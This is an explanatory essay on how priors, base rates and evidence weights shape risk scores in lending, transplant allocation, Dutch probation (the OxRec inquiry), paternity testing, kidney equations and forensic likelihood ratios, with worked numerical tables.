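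The older patient gains more than the younger one over five years but less over a lifetime. Because most recipients of either age survive for five years, the score depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas argued in 2024 that the five-year cap therefore works against younger patients. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) found that liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients after the scheme began.

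They also found that death rates became equal across the age range and that fewer patients died on the waiting list in the short term. A defender of the scheme could cite those results and add that survival forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they go. How quickly they deteriorate is a factual question, but survival data can't settle whether a year of life for a 30-year-old should count the same as a year for a 65-year-old, or whether preventing a death this year matters more than adding decades later. The scheme's name and stated aim don't settle these questions either, since "benefit" could describe either column of the table.

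The scheme is still running. NHSBT, the health service body responsible for organ transplants in the UK, says in its monitoring report on the first 90 months that it updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022. Better estimates can improve the five-year forecasts, but the score would need a longer horizon to count the sixth year, and NHSBT does not appear to have lengthened it.

### Whom to compare a person with

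Suppose the lender starts from a base rate of 5% instead of 10%. The prior odds are then 5/95, or 1/19. The missed payment multiplies them by 6, which gives 6/19, a probability of 24%. That is below the lender's threshold of one third, so the applicant refused at 40% now gets the loan, although the applicant's file and the weight of the missed payment have not changed.

Both base rates can be correct. Of the lender's 1,000 applicants, say that 400 already had an account and 600 were new.

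| | Applicants | Defaults | Base rate | With a missed payment | Of these, default | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 400 | 20 | 5% | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| New customers | 600 | 80 | 13.3% | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 150 | 60 | 40% |

An existing customer with a missed payment belongs to both the first row and the last. Among all applicants like this one, 40% default, but among existing customers like this one, 24% do. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, writing that every person belongs to many groups and that the same event has a different frequency in each.

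The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. Here that favours the first row, because customer status is informative and the lender has no reason to ignore it. But narrower groups contain fewer cases, so their statistics are less reliable. Twelve defaults among 50 people give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%, which includes the lender's threshold. Adding the applicant's age, job and town would soon leave a group of one. Statisticians have good methods for balancing narrowness against reliability, such as pulling the estimates for small groups towards the average for everyone. Choosing among these methods calls for technical judgment more than moral judgment.

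Sometimes no narrower population is available. The 5% might come from five years of economic growth and the 10% from a period that includes a recession. The lender must set its terms before anyone knows which period next year's economy will resemble. A cautious lender's caution belongs in the threshold rather than in the choice of period.

Criminal justice agencies face the same problem, with larger differences. According to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), a government letter to the Dutch parliament, the justice ministry's research centre measures reoffending separately for people a court has found guilty, people leaving prison, and adults who have completed community service or probation supervision. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of former prisoners come into contact with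 the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or supervision. Part of the gap exists because people sent to prison are more likely to already have a criminal record.

The score for someone who left prison five years ago and has just finished community service could start from either rate. People awaiting trial are not one of the three groups, so neither rate fits them. Using the rate for convicted people to score a suspect assumes that the suspect is like them, but the suspect may be innocent.

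### Base rates by sex, race and neighbourhood

Suppose the lender's 5% is instead the default rate among women and the 10% the rate among men. By the same arithmetic, a woman with a missed payment has a 24% probability of default and gets the loan, while a man with the same file has a 40% probability and does not. In the United States, Regulation B forbids this. A lender may use a 5% default rate for existing customers but not for women, even when the two figures are equally accurate.

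If women and men apply in equal numbers and the lender ignores sex, everyone starts with an estimated default risk of 7.5%. A missed payment raises it to 32.7%, just under the threshold, so the lender accepts both applicants. The estimate is right on average but too high for women and too low for men. Women with clean files lose a little, men with missed payments gain a lot, and the lender bears the extra defaults. Ignoring a group difference therefore also distributes gains and losses, and a lawmaker who requires it has to think the principle justifies them.

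Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that treats the sexes alike will overstate the risk that women pose. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS may take sex into account, on the ground that doing so makes the tool more accurate. OxRec also takes sex into account, and gives women a much lower starting point. Its coefficient for being female is −1.364 when it predicts violence, so a woman's predicted rate of violent reoffending is about a quarter of that of a man who is otherwise the same. The Dutch state secretary for justice told members of parliament that weighing differences by sex, age or addiction can be justified, but that someone has to give the reasons (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering'*).

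The objection to separate base rates is strongest for race. The argument that it is unfair to judge people by what others in their group have done would count against every score, because every score is based on what other people have done. The loan applicant's 40%, for example, comes entirely from the conduct of earlier applicants with missed payments. A better version of the argument would allow facts that people can affect, such as missing a payment, but not facts they were born with. That would rule out race, but it would also rule out sex and age, which courts and doctors commonly use.

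Another argument against separate base rates is that they can carry past treatment into new decisions. This happens if one group has a higher recorded rate because the police watch it more closely or because lenders once refused it credit. The strength of the argument depends partly on the facts. It is strong for arrest rates by neighbourhood, as the two neighbourhoods with 40 offenders each illustrate, and much weaker for the lower rate of violence among women, which appears in nearly every source of crime data. Someone can therefore accept a base rate that differs by sex and reject one that differs by race without contradiction, but the reasons have to be about history and harm as well as accuracy.

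### The OxRec inquiry

The inquiry into OxRec is the most detailed public account of how these choices can go wrong once a score is in use. Probation officers in the Netherlands write reports advising prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people, and from 2018 they used OxRec in every report. The officer enters thirteen facts about the person, such as age, sentence length, work and drug use. Each fact raises or lowers a total, and a formula turns the total into a probability of reoffending within one year and within two.

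Officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final assessment agreed with its risk category in 78% of cases. The inspectorate could not tell how often they would have reached the same view without it. The software displayed the OxRec result immediately before asking for the officer's assessment, and a training podcast compared an officer's unaided judgment to tossing a coin.

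Some of the defects the inspectors found were plain errors. OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else because the two groups reoffend at different rates, so the choice of formula largely serves as a prior. The probation service's software applied each formula to the wrong group from the day it went into use. As a result, the probabilities were too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

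The Dutch reoffending rates give a rough idea of the effect, although OxRec's own formulas work differently. Suppose the prior is 48% for former prisoners and 34% for the others, and other facts about a person multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.5. The former prisoner should then score 58%, which OxRec would call high risk, and the other person 44%, which is medium. If the priors were swapped, the former prisoner would be rated medium risk and the other person high.

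The first error partly masked a second. The software treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, which would have given them the wrong formula, but the two formulas were already swapped, so they got the right one. The third error was in the coefficient for drug problems, which should have been 0.571 when OxRec predicted any reoffending but was 0.512 in the code. Nobody would defend any of these three errors as a value judgment, and running a few published examples through the software could have exposed them.

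Other defects arose because the probation service had left factual questions open. Oxford researchers had estimated OxRec's weights from 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons at some time between 2001 and 2009. From 2018 until February 2026, the Dutch service applied those weights to prisoners, people with other sentences and suspects. Before the launch, the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They corrected this by multiplying every prediction by the same factor, so that the average matched the Dutch rate.

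That correction repairs the base rate, but it doesn't change the evidence weights and can't improve the ranking of people by risk, which was worse in the Netherlands. The chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than one who did not was 75% in Sweden and 68% in the Dutch test. Random scoring would give 50%. Different definitions may have contributed. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. Eleven of the thirteen facts were defined differently in the Netherlands. The probation service never re-estimated the weights on Dutch data, and it did not test the tool regularly after 2018.

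The Dutch version also left out two facts that the original had used. The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, and its estimates were too low for people who did. The omission was a makeshift response to missing data, though someone could also have defended it on the ground that courts should not count illness against a defendant.

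The probation service deliberately dropped migration background, because the Dutch constitution forbids distinguishing people by ethnicity. That was a defensible value judgment, but the way the service carried it out involved another choice. The software gives every person 30.75% of the original coefficient for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. Everyone therefore gets the average effect for those prisoners, though none of the people being scored belongs to that population.

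The inspectorate would have preferred to re-estimate the whole model without the variable, because all the weights depend on one another. That is the right choice for accuracy. But when a developer removes ethnicity and re-estimates, variables correlated with ethnicity, possibly including OxRec's neighbourhood and income, take over part of its weight. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor argued in 2011 for estimating a model with the sensitive variable included and then giving everyone its average value, to prevent this. On that view, the Dutch method was sound except that it used a Swedish average.

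The inquiry's most widely reported result is that OxRec would have put people in a different risk category for any reoffending in about 21% of cases if the service had applied it as intended. The category was too low in 14.4% of cases and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, the category would have changed in about 6% of cases.

These percentages are shares of answer combinations, not of real cases. The inspectors generated every possible combination, more than 2.9 million in total, and calculated the risk for each with and without the defects. A combination that fits thousands of people counted as much as one that fits nobody, so the share among the 43,500 actual uses a year could be higher or lower.

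The 21% also includes both errors and the effects of a policy choice. The inspectors used the original tool, which includes migration background, as their benchmark. They therefore counted people as misclassified if their category differed only because the Dutch software ignored ethnic origin, just as they counted people scored with the wrong formula. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's response to the inquiry, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary attributed the whole 21% to faults in the software. The inspectorate did not publish separate figures for errors and policy.

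The probation service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report became public. It had known the provisional findings since the previous July and had corrected the placement of the two formulas that autumn. The state secretary told parliament in Van Bruggen (2026), *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, that the service could not responsibly have paused the tool sooner because its officers first needed new working arrangements. Officers now assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire and can ask a colleague to check the result.

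The errors' effect on sentences is unknown. The ministry says it cannot reconstruct whether officers would have given different advice, and it knows of no case in which the tool demonstrably led to a harsher punishment. The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all the software and investigating whether any variables discriminate. Van Bruggen said the service will remove a variable only if the distinction that variable makes is unjustified. Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* that Amnesty called on governments in June to ban risk profiling altogether and on Dutch agencies to stop using it in the meantime. The state secretary promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

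### Priors set by convention

OxRec gave suspects a starting probability taken from convicted people. In some legal settings, experts have instead used a fixed number that describes no population. The standard example is paternity testing.

A laboratory compares the DNA of a child, the mother and a possible father, and calculates a likelihood ratio called the paternity index. An index of 100 means that the results are 100 times more probable if the man is the father than if an unrelated man is. To turn the index into a probability of paternity, the laboratory needs a prior, and by convention it uses 50%. The prior odds are then 1, and the probability is the index divided by the index plus one. The Uniform Parentage Act of 2000, a model law for US states, presumes that a man is the father if the index is at least 100 and the probability, calculated with a prior of 50%, is at least 99%.

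The 50% prior isn't neutral about the facts, because the share of men in such cases who are the father might not be half, and might be far higher. People defend it as neutral between the man and the mother, and it is consistent, since two laboratories with the same results will report the same percentage. The choice of prior rarely matters in civil cases with a high paternity index, but it matters much more when paternity is the evidence for a crime.

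In *State v. Skipper* (1994), Connecticut prosecuted a man for sexually assaulting a girl who had become pregnant. An expert testified that the paternity index was 3,496, which with a 50% prior gave a 99.97% probability of paternity. The Connecticut Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the 50% prior conflicts with the presumption of innocence because jurors would have to assume, before weighing the other evidence, that the defendant is as likely as not to have committed the act. The objection was to the percentage, since the paternity index can be calculated without a prior.

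The court reasoned that if the presumption meant a prior of zero, the probability of paternity would be zero whatever the test found, because zero multiplied by any index is zero. It concluded that Bayes' rule and the presumption are incompatible, and it thought that asking jurors to choose their own prior would not help.

The usual reply is that some prior is unavoidable. Suppose a juror hears that the results are 3,496 times more probable if the defendant is the father. To get from that likelihood ratio to the conclusion that he is the father, the juror needs a view of how plausible the charge was without the test. Withholding the percentage leaves that view unstated. Worse, some jurors will read an index of 3,496 as odds of 3,496 to 1 that the man is guilty, which is the result of using the 50% prior that the court rejected.

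The presumption of innocence can also be read more weakly than as a prior of zero, so that jurors start with the defendant as they would with any other man who could have been the father. In a city with 100,000 such men, the prior is 1 in 100,000, and a paternity index of 3,496 raises it to only about 3.4%. Any further increase would have to come from the girl's testimony and the other evidence. This reading is coherent and generous to defendants, but it makes the prior depend on where one draws the city's boundary, which is the reference class problem again.

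Other courts have preferred to show the results for several priors. In *Plemel v. Walter* (1987), a civil paternity case, the Oregon Supreme Court required experts to be ready to calculate the probability from more than one assumption about the other evidence. In *State v. Spann* (1993), a criminal case against a jail officer, an expert had told the jury that the probability of paternity was 96.55%, which corresponds to an index of 28. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that he should have a new trial. Unlike the court in Connecticut, it was open to letting jurors apply a prior of their own with a range of worked results in front of them. Such a range for the two criminal cases would look like this:

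| Prior | Spann, index 28 | Skipper, index 3,496 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.6% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 75.7% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 22.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 77.8% |

The convention matters far more in Spann than in Skipper, a difference that a single percentage doesn't show. A juror who thought the rest of the evidence made the charge 10% likely could accept the expert's conclusion in Skipper but would have strong reason to doubt it in Spann.

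Showing several priors also has weaknesses. A juror may count the same testimony twice, once when choosing a row and again when weighing all the evidence. The expert also decides which rows to print, and a table that stops at 10% would suggest that no reasonable person could start lower. Even so, the jurors can see that the percentage depends on an assumption, and can ask the expert where that assumption came from.

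## Setting the weight of each piece of evidence

A lender with good records can calculate evidence weights by counting, but a forensic scientist often has to set them by judgment. Lawmakers or medical societies may remove a weight because they think the fact should not count.

### Points on a credit scorecard

The missed payment in the loan example was either in the file or not, but most entries in a credit file can take many values, which a conventional scorecard groups into bands. The developer then calculates each band's weight of evidence from its share of all defaulters and its share of all repayers. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants divide as follows by how much of their available credit they are using.

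| Credit in use | Repaid | Defaulted | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 450 | 20 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −26 |
| 30–59% | 270 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–89% | 135 | 30 | 2 | 0.69 | 20 |
| 90% or more | 45 | 20 | 4 | 1.39 | 40 |

The top band contains 20 of the 100 defaulters (20%) and 45 of the 900 repayers (5%), so its likelihood ratio is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The last column uses a common scale on which every 20 points double the odds of default. If the lender knows nothing else about an applicant in this band, the odds of default are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31%, which is just under the lender's threshold of one third.

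The developer chose the bands, and different bands would give different points. Merging the top two puts 50 defaulters and 180 repayers in one band, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and 26 points. The estimated risk of default then falls from 31% to 22% for someone using 95% of their credit, and rises from 18% to 22% for someone using 65%. If the applicant using 95% also has a new bank account, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, the estimate is 36% with separate bands and the loan is refused, but 26% with merged bands and the loan is approved.

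There are sound reasons to merge the bands. Twenty defaulters is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the top band's ratio runs from about 2.5 to 6.5. Lenders also like points to rise steadily with credit use, partly because points that rise and fall are hard to explain to a refused applicant. With many more records, developers could use narrow bands, and two developers would assign nearly the same points.

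Developers must also decide how to handle bands with few cases. If a developer gives a separate band to the four applicants who had gone over their credit limit, all of whom repaid, the likelihood ratio is zero, so anyone over the limit gets a default risk of zero however bad the rest of their file is. Developers avoid this by smoothing, or adding imaginary cases to the counts. Adding half a case to each count gives a ratio of exactly 1, so being over the limit has no effect. Adding a whole case gives 1.8, which counts against the applicant. Adding ten applicants who default at the lender's usual rate of 10% gives 0.69, which counts in the applicant's favour. Four cases are too few to tell which of these is right, and a careful developer would put the four back in the band below.

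Rounding to whole points does little harm on a fine scale. When 20 points double the odds, rounding one weight changes the odds by less than 2%. The effect is larger in tools that people fill in by hand, which often have only a few points. If one point doubles the odds, the missed payment's ratio of 6 rounds to three points, which stand for a ratio of 8, and the 0.4 for low credit use rounds to minus one point, or 0.5. If the two facts are treated as independent, an applicant with both has a default risk of 21% on the exact weights and 31% on the rounded ones.

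In exchange, people can follow the calculation. Dutch probation officers use three tools that score men suspected or convicted of sexual offences in whole points. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the officers can see which answers contributed most to a result from these tools, whereas the software does not show them the coefficients of OxRec, the general reoffending tool. But nobody has tested in the Netherlands whether scores on STATIC-99R, the best known of the three, match actual reoffending rates, so an officer can see how a man scored 6 without knowing whether a 6 deserves the label "high risk".

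### The applicants nobody lent to

The example so far assumes that the lender made a loan to all 1,000 applicants and saw whether each one repaid. Real lenders refuse some applicants, and nobody learns whether those people would have repaid. Credit analysts call attempts to estimate these missing outcomes reject inference.

Suppose the lender also refused 100 applicants who were using 90% or more of their credit, and refused nobody else. The points for that band depend on what the developer assumes about those applicants.

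| Assumption about the 100 refused applicants | Default rate in the band | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 31% | 4 | 40 |
| They would default as often as accepted applicants in the band | 31% | 3.3 | 34 |
| They would default twice as often | 49% | 5.7 | 50 |
| They would all default | 73% | 12 | 72 |

The band's default rate is the same in the second row, but its points fall because the extra defaults raise the base rate for all applicants, which makes the band stand out less. An applicant in the band gets the same 31% either way.

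The second assumption is probably too lenient. A lender that accepted 65 people from a risky band presumably chose those whose files were otherwise good, so the refused applicants were probably worse risks. The last assumption is certainly too harsh. A lender that treats all refused applicants as defaulters will refuse everybody in the band, so it will never collect the repayment records that could show the assumption is wrong.

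Two kinds of data can narrow the range. A credit bureau can show how refused applicants handled loans they got elsewhere, although those applicants will again be the better risks. Or the lender can approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This avoids that bias but causes some extra defaults, which harm both the lender and the borrowers.

### Removing a fact on principle

In the cases so far, everyone has wanted the weight that best fits the facts. But people sometimes decide to give a fact no weight even though it predicts the outcome. The clearest recent example comes from medicine.

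Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. The estimate is not a probability, but it comes from an equation that combines weighted facts, much as a risk score does. An equation that many US laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied the rate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying research had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same true filtration rate. For a 60-year-old man with 1.8 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre, it gave 46 if he was Black and 40 if he was not. A lower rate means worse kidneys, so the same blood test made a Black patient look healthier. US patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls to 20, so the multiplier could also delay when a Black patient's waiting time began.

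In 2021 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, the research group that developed the equation, tested ways of removing race from it by comparing the resulting estimates with directly measured filtration rates. The table gives the typical error in the equation's units.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the multiplier for race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
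| Delete the multiplier and change nothing else | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Re-estimate all the weights without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier puts all the resulting error on Black patients. Re-estimating the other weights as well splits the error between Black patients and everyone else, and the man in the example gets 43 whatever his race. A task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended the re-estimated equation that September.

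Accuracy alone does not favour that choice, because the old equation had a similar error for Black patients and a much smaller one for everyone else. The direction of the error mattered more. An equation that makes kidneys look too healthy can delay a referral, and one that makes them look too sick can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or turn down a would-be donor. The task force also objected to treating a social category as a biological one. Race had been a poor proxy for something that a blood test for cystatin C can help to measure, which eases the dilemma. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys clear, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. An equation that uses both substances without race was more accurate than one that uses creatinine alone, and the gap between the groups was smaller.

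In 2023, the American Heart Association also removed race from its equations for the risk of heart attack and stroke, which had used separate formulas for Black and white patients. Removing race changed who qualifies for preventive drugs. The new equations, called PREVENT, add kidney function, and doctors can also enter a deprivation index for the area where the patient lives.

### The dispute over neighbourhood and income

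An area's deprivation is accepted as a factor in a heart-risk equation, but a similar factor has caused years of argument in Dutch probation work. The probation service's tool, OxRec, has no question about ethnicity, but it uses a neighbourhood score and the person's income level. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that people with a migration background are concentrated in some neighbourhoods, so the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that none of OxRec's questions concerned ethnicity. The minister responsible said that the tool selected people by socio-economic status, not race or origin.

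Neither reply answers the objection, because a fact can correlate with ethnicity without mentioning it. The inspectorate noted that neither the minister nor the service explained why the neighbourhood score would not work as a stand-in. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, classes neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. In its view, a public body may use such facts only if it shows that they substantially improve the tool, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm, and if it keeps monitoring the tool's quality.

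The probation service had never compared OxRec with and without the two facts, so it could not show that they improved the tool. It had also defended itself by arguing that the neighbourhood score barely mattered, since it changed the predicted probabilities by 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate concluded from this that a fact with so little effect was unlikely to make the tool substantially better. The effect of removing income remains unknown.

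### The case for using every fact and the case for leaving some out

The case for using every available fact is strongest when the score serves the person it describes. A patient deciding whether to take a drug is better off with a more accurate estimate. Leaving a fact out also spreads the error over people who may be harmed without knowing it, as the kidney equations illustrate. Another argument is statistical, and *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes it as widely accepted. If a fact helps predict the outcome, including it improves the score, and if it doesn't, the fitting procedure will ignore it. On this view, a developer doesn't need a theory of why a fact predicts the outcome.

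The case for leaving facts out is strongest when a court detains someone, because the court is not acting for that person's benefit. A defendant whose risk score goes up because of an address can object that moving house would lower it without changing anything about their behaviour. As with base rates, past treatment may also have produced the link between address and risk. People who make this case should admit that leaving facts out can make the score less accurate, and that this harms others, such as the victims of crimes a better tool might have helped to prevent. The loss of accuracy is small when other facts carry most of the same information.

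Someone can, without contradiction, accept a deprivation index in a heart-risk equation and reject a neighbourhood score in a courtroom, because a high score leads to an offer of treatment in the clinic but can lead to a harsher sentence in court.

### When an extra fact makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a flaw in the statistical argument, which relies on the recorded outcome being the one people care about. When records systematically distort the outcome (label bias), an additional fact can improve the prediction of the record but worsen the prediction of the real event.

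Suppose people on probation in each of two neighbourhoods commit four offences a year on average. The police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. One person from each was arrested twice last year, so the first probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If people's offending tends to move halfway back to the average, next year the first person will commit four offences and can expect two arrests, and the second will commit six and can expect one and a half.

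A score trained on arrests that includes the neighbourhood will rank the first person as the greater risk, although the second will commit 50% more offences. A score that leaves out the neighbourhood gives both people the same risk, which is also wrong, but less so.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a rule. Compare people who are alike on every other fact in the score. If the extra fact goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse, leave it out. They proved that this improves the prediction of the true outcome when the score is linear in the extra fact. Their proof compares the two scores' average squared errors, and the comparison comes down to the following, with both terms measured among people who are alike on the other facts:

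change in error from adding the fact = extra variation in the predictions − 2 × covariance of the predictions with the true outcome

Extra variation does harm unless it follows the truth closely enough, so the rule catches only the clearest cases. A fact that points in the right direction can still do harm if the records greatly overstate its importance.

They tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One score used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They could not observe actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how offending differs between districts. The score without location was better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others with the same record, and the score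 with location was better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely. A developer therefore cannot decide from arrest records alone whether to include location, and has to rely on other evidence, such as surveys of crime, or on an assumption.

Their second test used a synthetic copy of the health care data in which cost had served as a measure of illness. It compared a score that predicted cost from 150 facts with one that used only the 128 facts about current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the second score identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it led to more Black patients being enrolled. Predicting a different outcome is still the better remedy, as the original study of the health care score showed. But a hospital that has only cost to predict can do better by leaving out those other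 facts.

The finding applies less well to lending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that more information helps on average when errors in the records are random and unrelated to the facts in the score. A bank knows whether a payment arrived, so its records measure default much more accurately than arrest records measure crime. A lender will therefore usually need a reason other than accuracy to drop a predictive fact.

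### Likelihood ratios from experts

A forensic scientist who finds glass on a suspect's jacket rarely has thousands of similar cases to count. Instead, the scientist judges how probable the findings would be if the glass came from the broken window, and how probable if it came from elsewhere, and reports the ratio of these two probabilities. Guidance from Europe's network of forensic institutes recommends this form of reporting. It seems to divide the work fairly, since the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and each juror supplies the prior.

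Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), think this division is based on a mistake. Their first draft (2016) was subtitled "Whose Prior, Whose Likelihood, and Whom Are We Kidding?" The published version, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017), has a milder subtitle, "A Closer Look".

Bayes' rule is a way for a person to combine their own prior odds with their own likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer argue that nothing in the theory supports multiplying a juror's prior odds by an expert's ratio, which mixes the beliefs of two people. The objection matters because sensible people may arrive at different ratios. Lund and Iyer give several reasons for this, and the most instructive concerns what it means for the suspect not to be the source.

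The bottom half of the ratio is the probability of the evidence if someone else was the source, and that depends on who else it might have been. It is an average over the alternatives, weighted by how plausible each one is:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the suspect is the source ÷ weighted average of its probability under each alternative

A paternity index, such as the 3,496 in *State v. Skipper*, is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the accused is the father than if an unrelated man is. Brothers share much of their DNA, so suppose the results were only 10 times more probable if the accused was the father than if his brother was. A juror who is sure that the father was a stranger if it wasn't the accused can use 3,496. If the juror instead thinks there is a 1% chance that this other man was the brother, the figure should be about 780, and at 10% it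 should be about 97. The index doesn't depend on a prior for guilt, but it does depend on a prior over the other possible fathers, which the laboratory has chosen without asking the jurors.

Lund and Iyer do not object to experts using likelihood ratios, but want them to report how much the ratio depends on their choices. They propose a "lattice of assumptions", a map of possible sets of assumptions from the loosest to the strictest. For each set, the analyst finds the highest and lowest ratio that any model satisfying it would give. The range narrows as the assumptions tighten, so they call the result an "uncertainty pyramid". A juror can use it to see how much of the expert's precision comes from data and how much from assumptions.

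### The replies

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, called Lund and Iyer's objection a straw man, saying that nobody has ever recommended that jurors replace their own likelihood ratio with the expert's. The expert states a ratio and explains the propositions, data and methods behind it, the other side cross-examines, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the ratio. Gittelson and colleagues also denied that a ratio has a true value that an uncertainty range could capture, since a probability describes somebody's state of knowledge. Every probability, even for the roll of a die, depends on judgments made before any calculation. In their view, Lund and Iyer examined the part of the uncertainty that is easy to calculate, which is often a small fraction of the total.

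They also worried about the argument's effect on courts. Lawyers in an Australian case used it 11 days after it appeared. If courts lose confidence in likelihood ratios, the likely replacement is a flat statement that two samples match, which hides all its assumptions.

The statistician Colin Aitken and several colleagues offered a different justification, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. It assumes that the value of a piece of evidence depends only on its probability if the prosecution is right and its probability if the defence is right. Adding the result of an irrelevant coin toss to the evidence halves both probabilities but cannot change the evidence's value. Only a measure that depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same, so the value of evidence has to be some function of the likelihood ratio.

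In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), Lund and Iyer welcomed the agreement that jurors must form their own ratio, but denied attacking a straw man. They quoted several forensic texts according to which the scientist supplies the ratio and Bayes' rule does the rest. Two of the quotations came from a 2020 article that shared eight authors with Gittelson and colleagues' reply. Aitken and another colleague had gone further and called a juror's use of the expert's ratio "an excellent method" of passing on information. Lund and Iyer accept Good's argument as an account of how one person should weigh evidence, but it does not follow that experts should communicate by announcing their own ratio.

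Their main new claim is that a statistician's expertise helps to rule out models that do not fit the data, but that choosing among the several models that usually remain is a personal preference. They illustrate this with a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Three observers correctly apply Bayes' rule to these tosses and reach different estimates of the chance of heads on the next toss. One is sure the machine is fair and arrives at 50%. Another starts with no idea of the machine's bias and arrives at 60%. A third suspects that the machine drifts, so that each toss tends to resemble the one before, and arrives at 32.5%.

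On this view, a juror should treat the expert's opinion as another piece of evidence and ask how often the expert gives such an opinion when it is true and when it is false. Suppose an examiner declares that two glass samples match. A juror who knows only that examiners do this more often when samples match than when they don't might reasonably give the statement a likelihood ratio of 2. If tests on known samples show that the examiner declares a match for 95% of matching pairs and 5% of non-matching pairs, the ratio approaches 19 as the number of tests grows. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to present their test results instead of urging jurors to adopt a particular ratio.

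Both sides say that a ratio is personal, and the same view appears in a forensic guide for DNA analysts, *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (2022). The two sides disagree over whether ordinary testimony gives jurors enough information to form their own ratio. Gittelson and colleagues are right that a juror may modify the expert's number, but a juror cannot do so sensibly without knowing what numbers other reasonable choices would have produced. Cross-examination brings that out only if the opposing lawyer knows what to ask.

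### One DNA sample, two ratios

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case from California in which two reasonable analyses of the same DNA evidence gave very different results. At the defendant's request, experts tested the drug packaging for his DNA. The sample was tiny and contained DNA from more than one person, so two computer programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, estimated how well the results fitted with him being a contributor. Both favoured the conclusion that he was not. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for that conclusion, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

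The gap between the two ratios matters when the other evidence is strong. If that evidence makes a juror 95% sure that the defendant's DNA is on the package, a ratio of 24 against its being there would lower the probability to 44%, while a ratio of 1.2 million would lower it to about 0.002%.

Thompson compared the programs locus by locus, a locus being one of the places in the genome that the test examines. He traced the difference to four kinds of choice:

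- the analytic threshold, which is the height a peak in the laboratory's readout must reach before the software counts it as DNA
- the share of the DNA that each program assigned to each contributor
- other parameters and methods in the two statistical models
- an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used to assign ratios at some loci

The threshold affected how much of the data each program used. In a *Commentary on* Thompson's report (2024), TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, stated that its program analysed 210 peaks at 21 loci. STRmix, with a threshold of 40 fluorescence units, analysed 24 peaks at 14 loci. Small peaks may be real DNA or noise, so discarding them loses information, but keeping them means relying on the software's model of noise.

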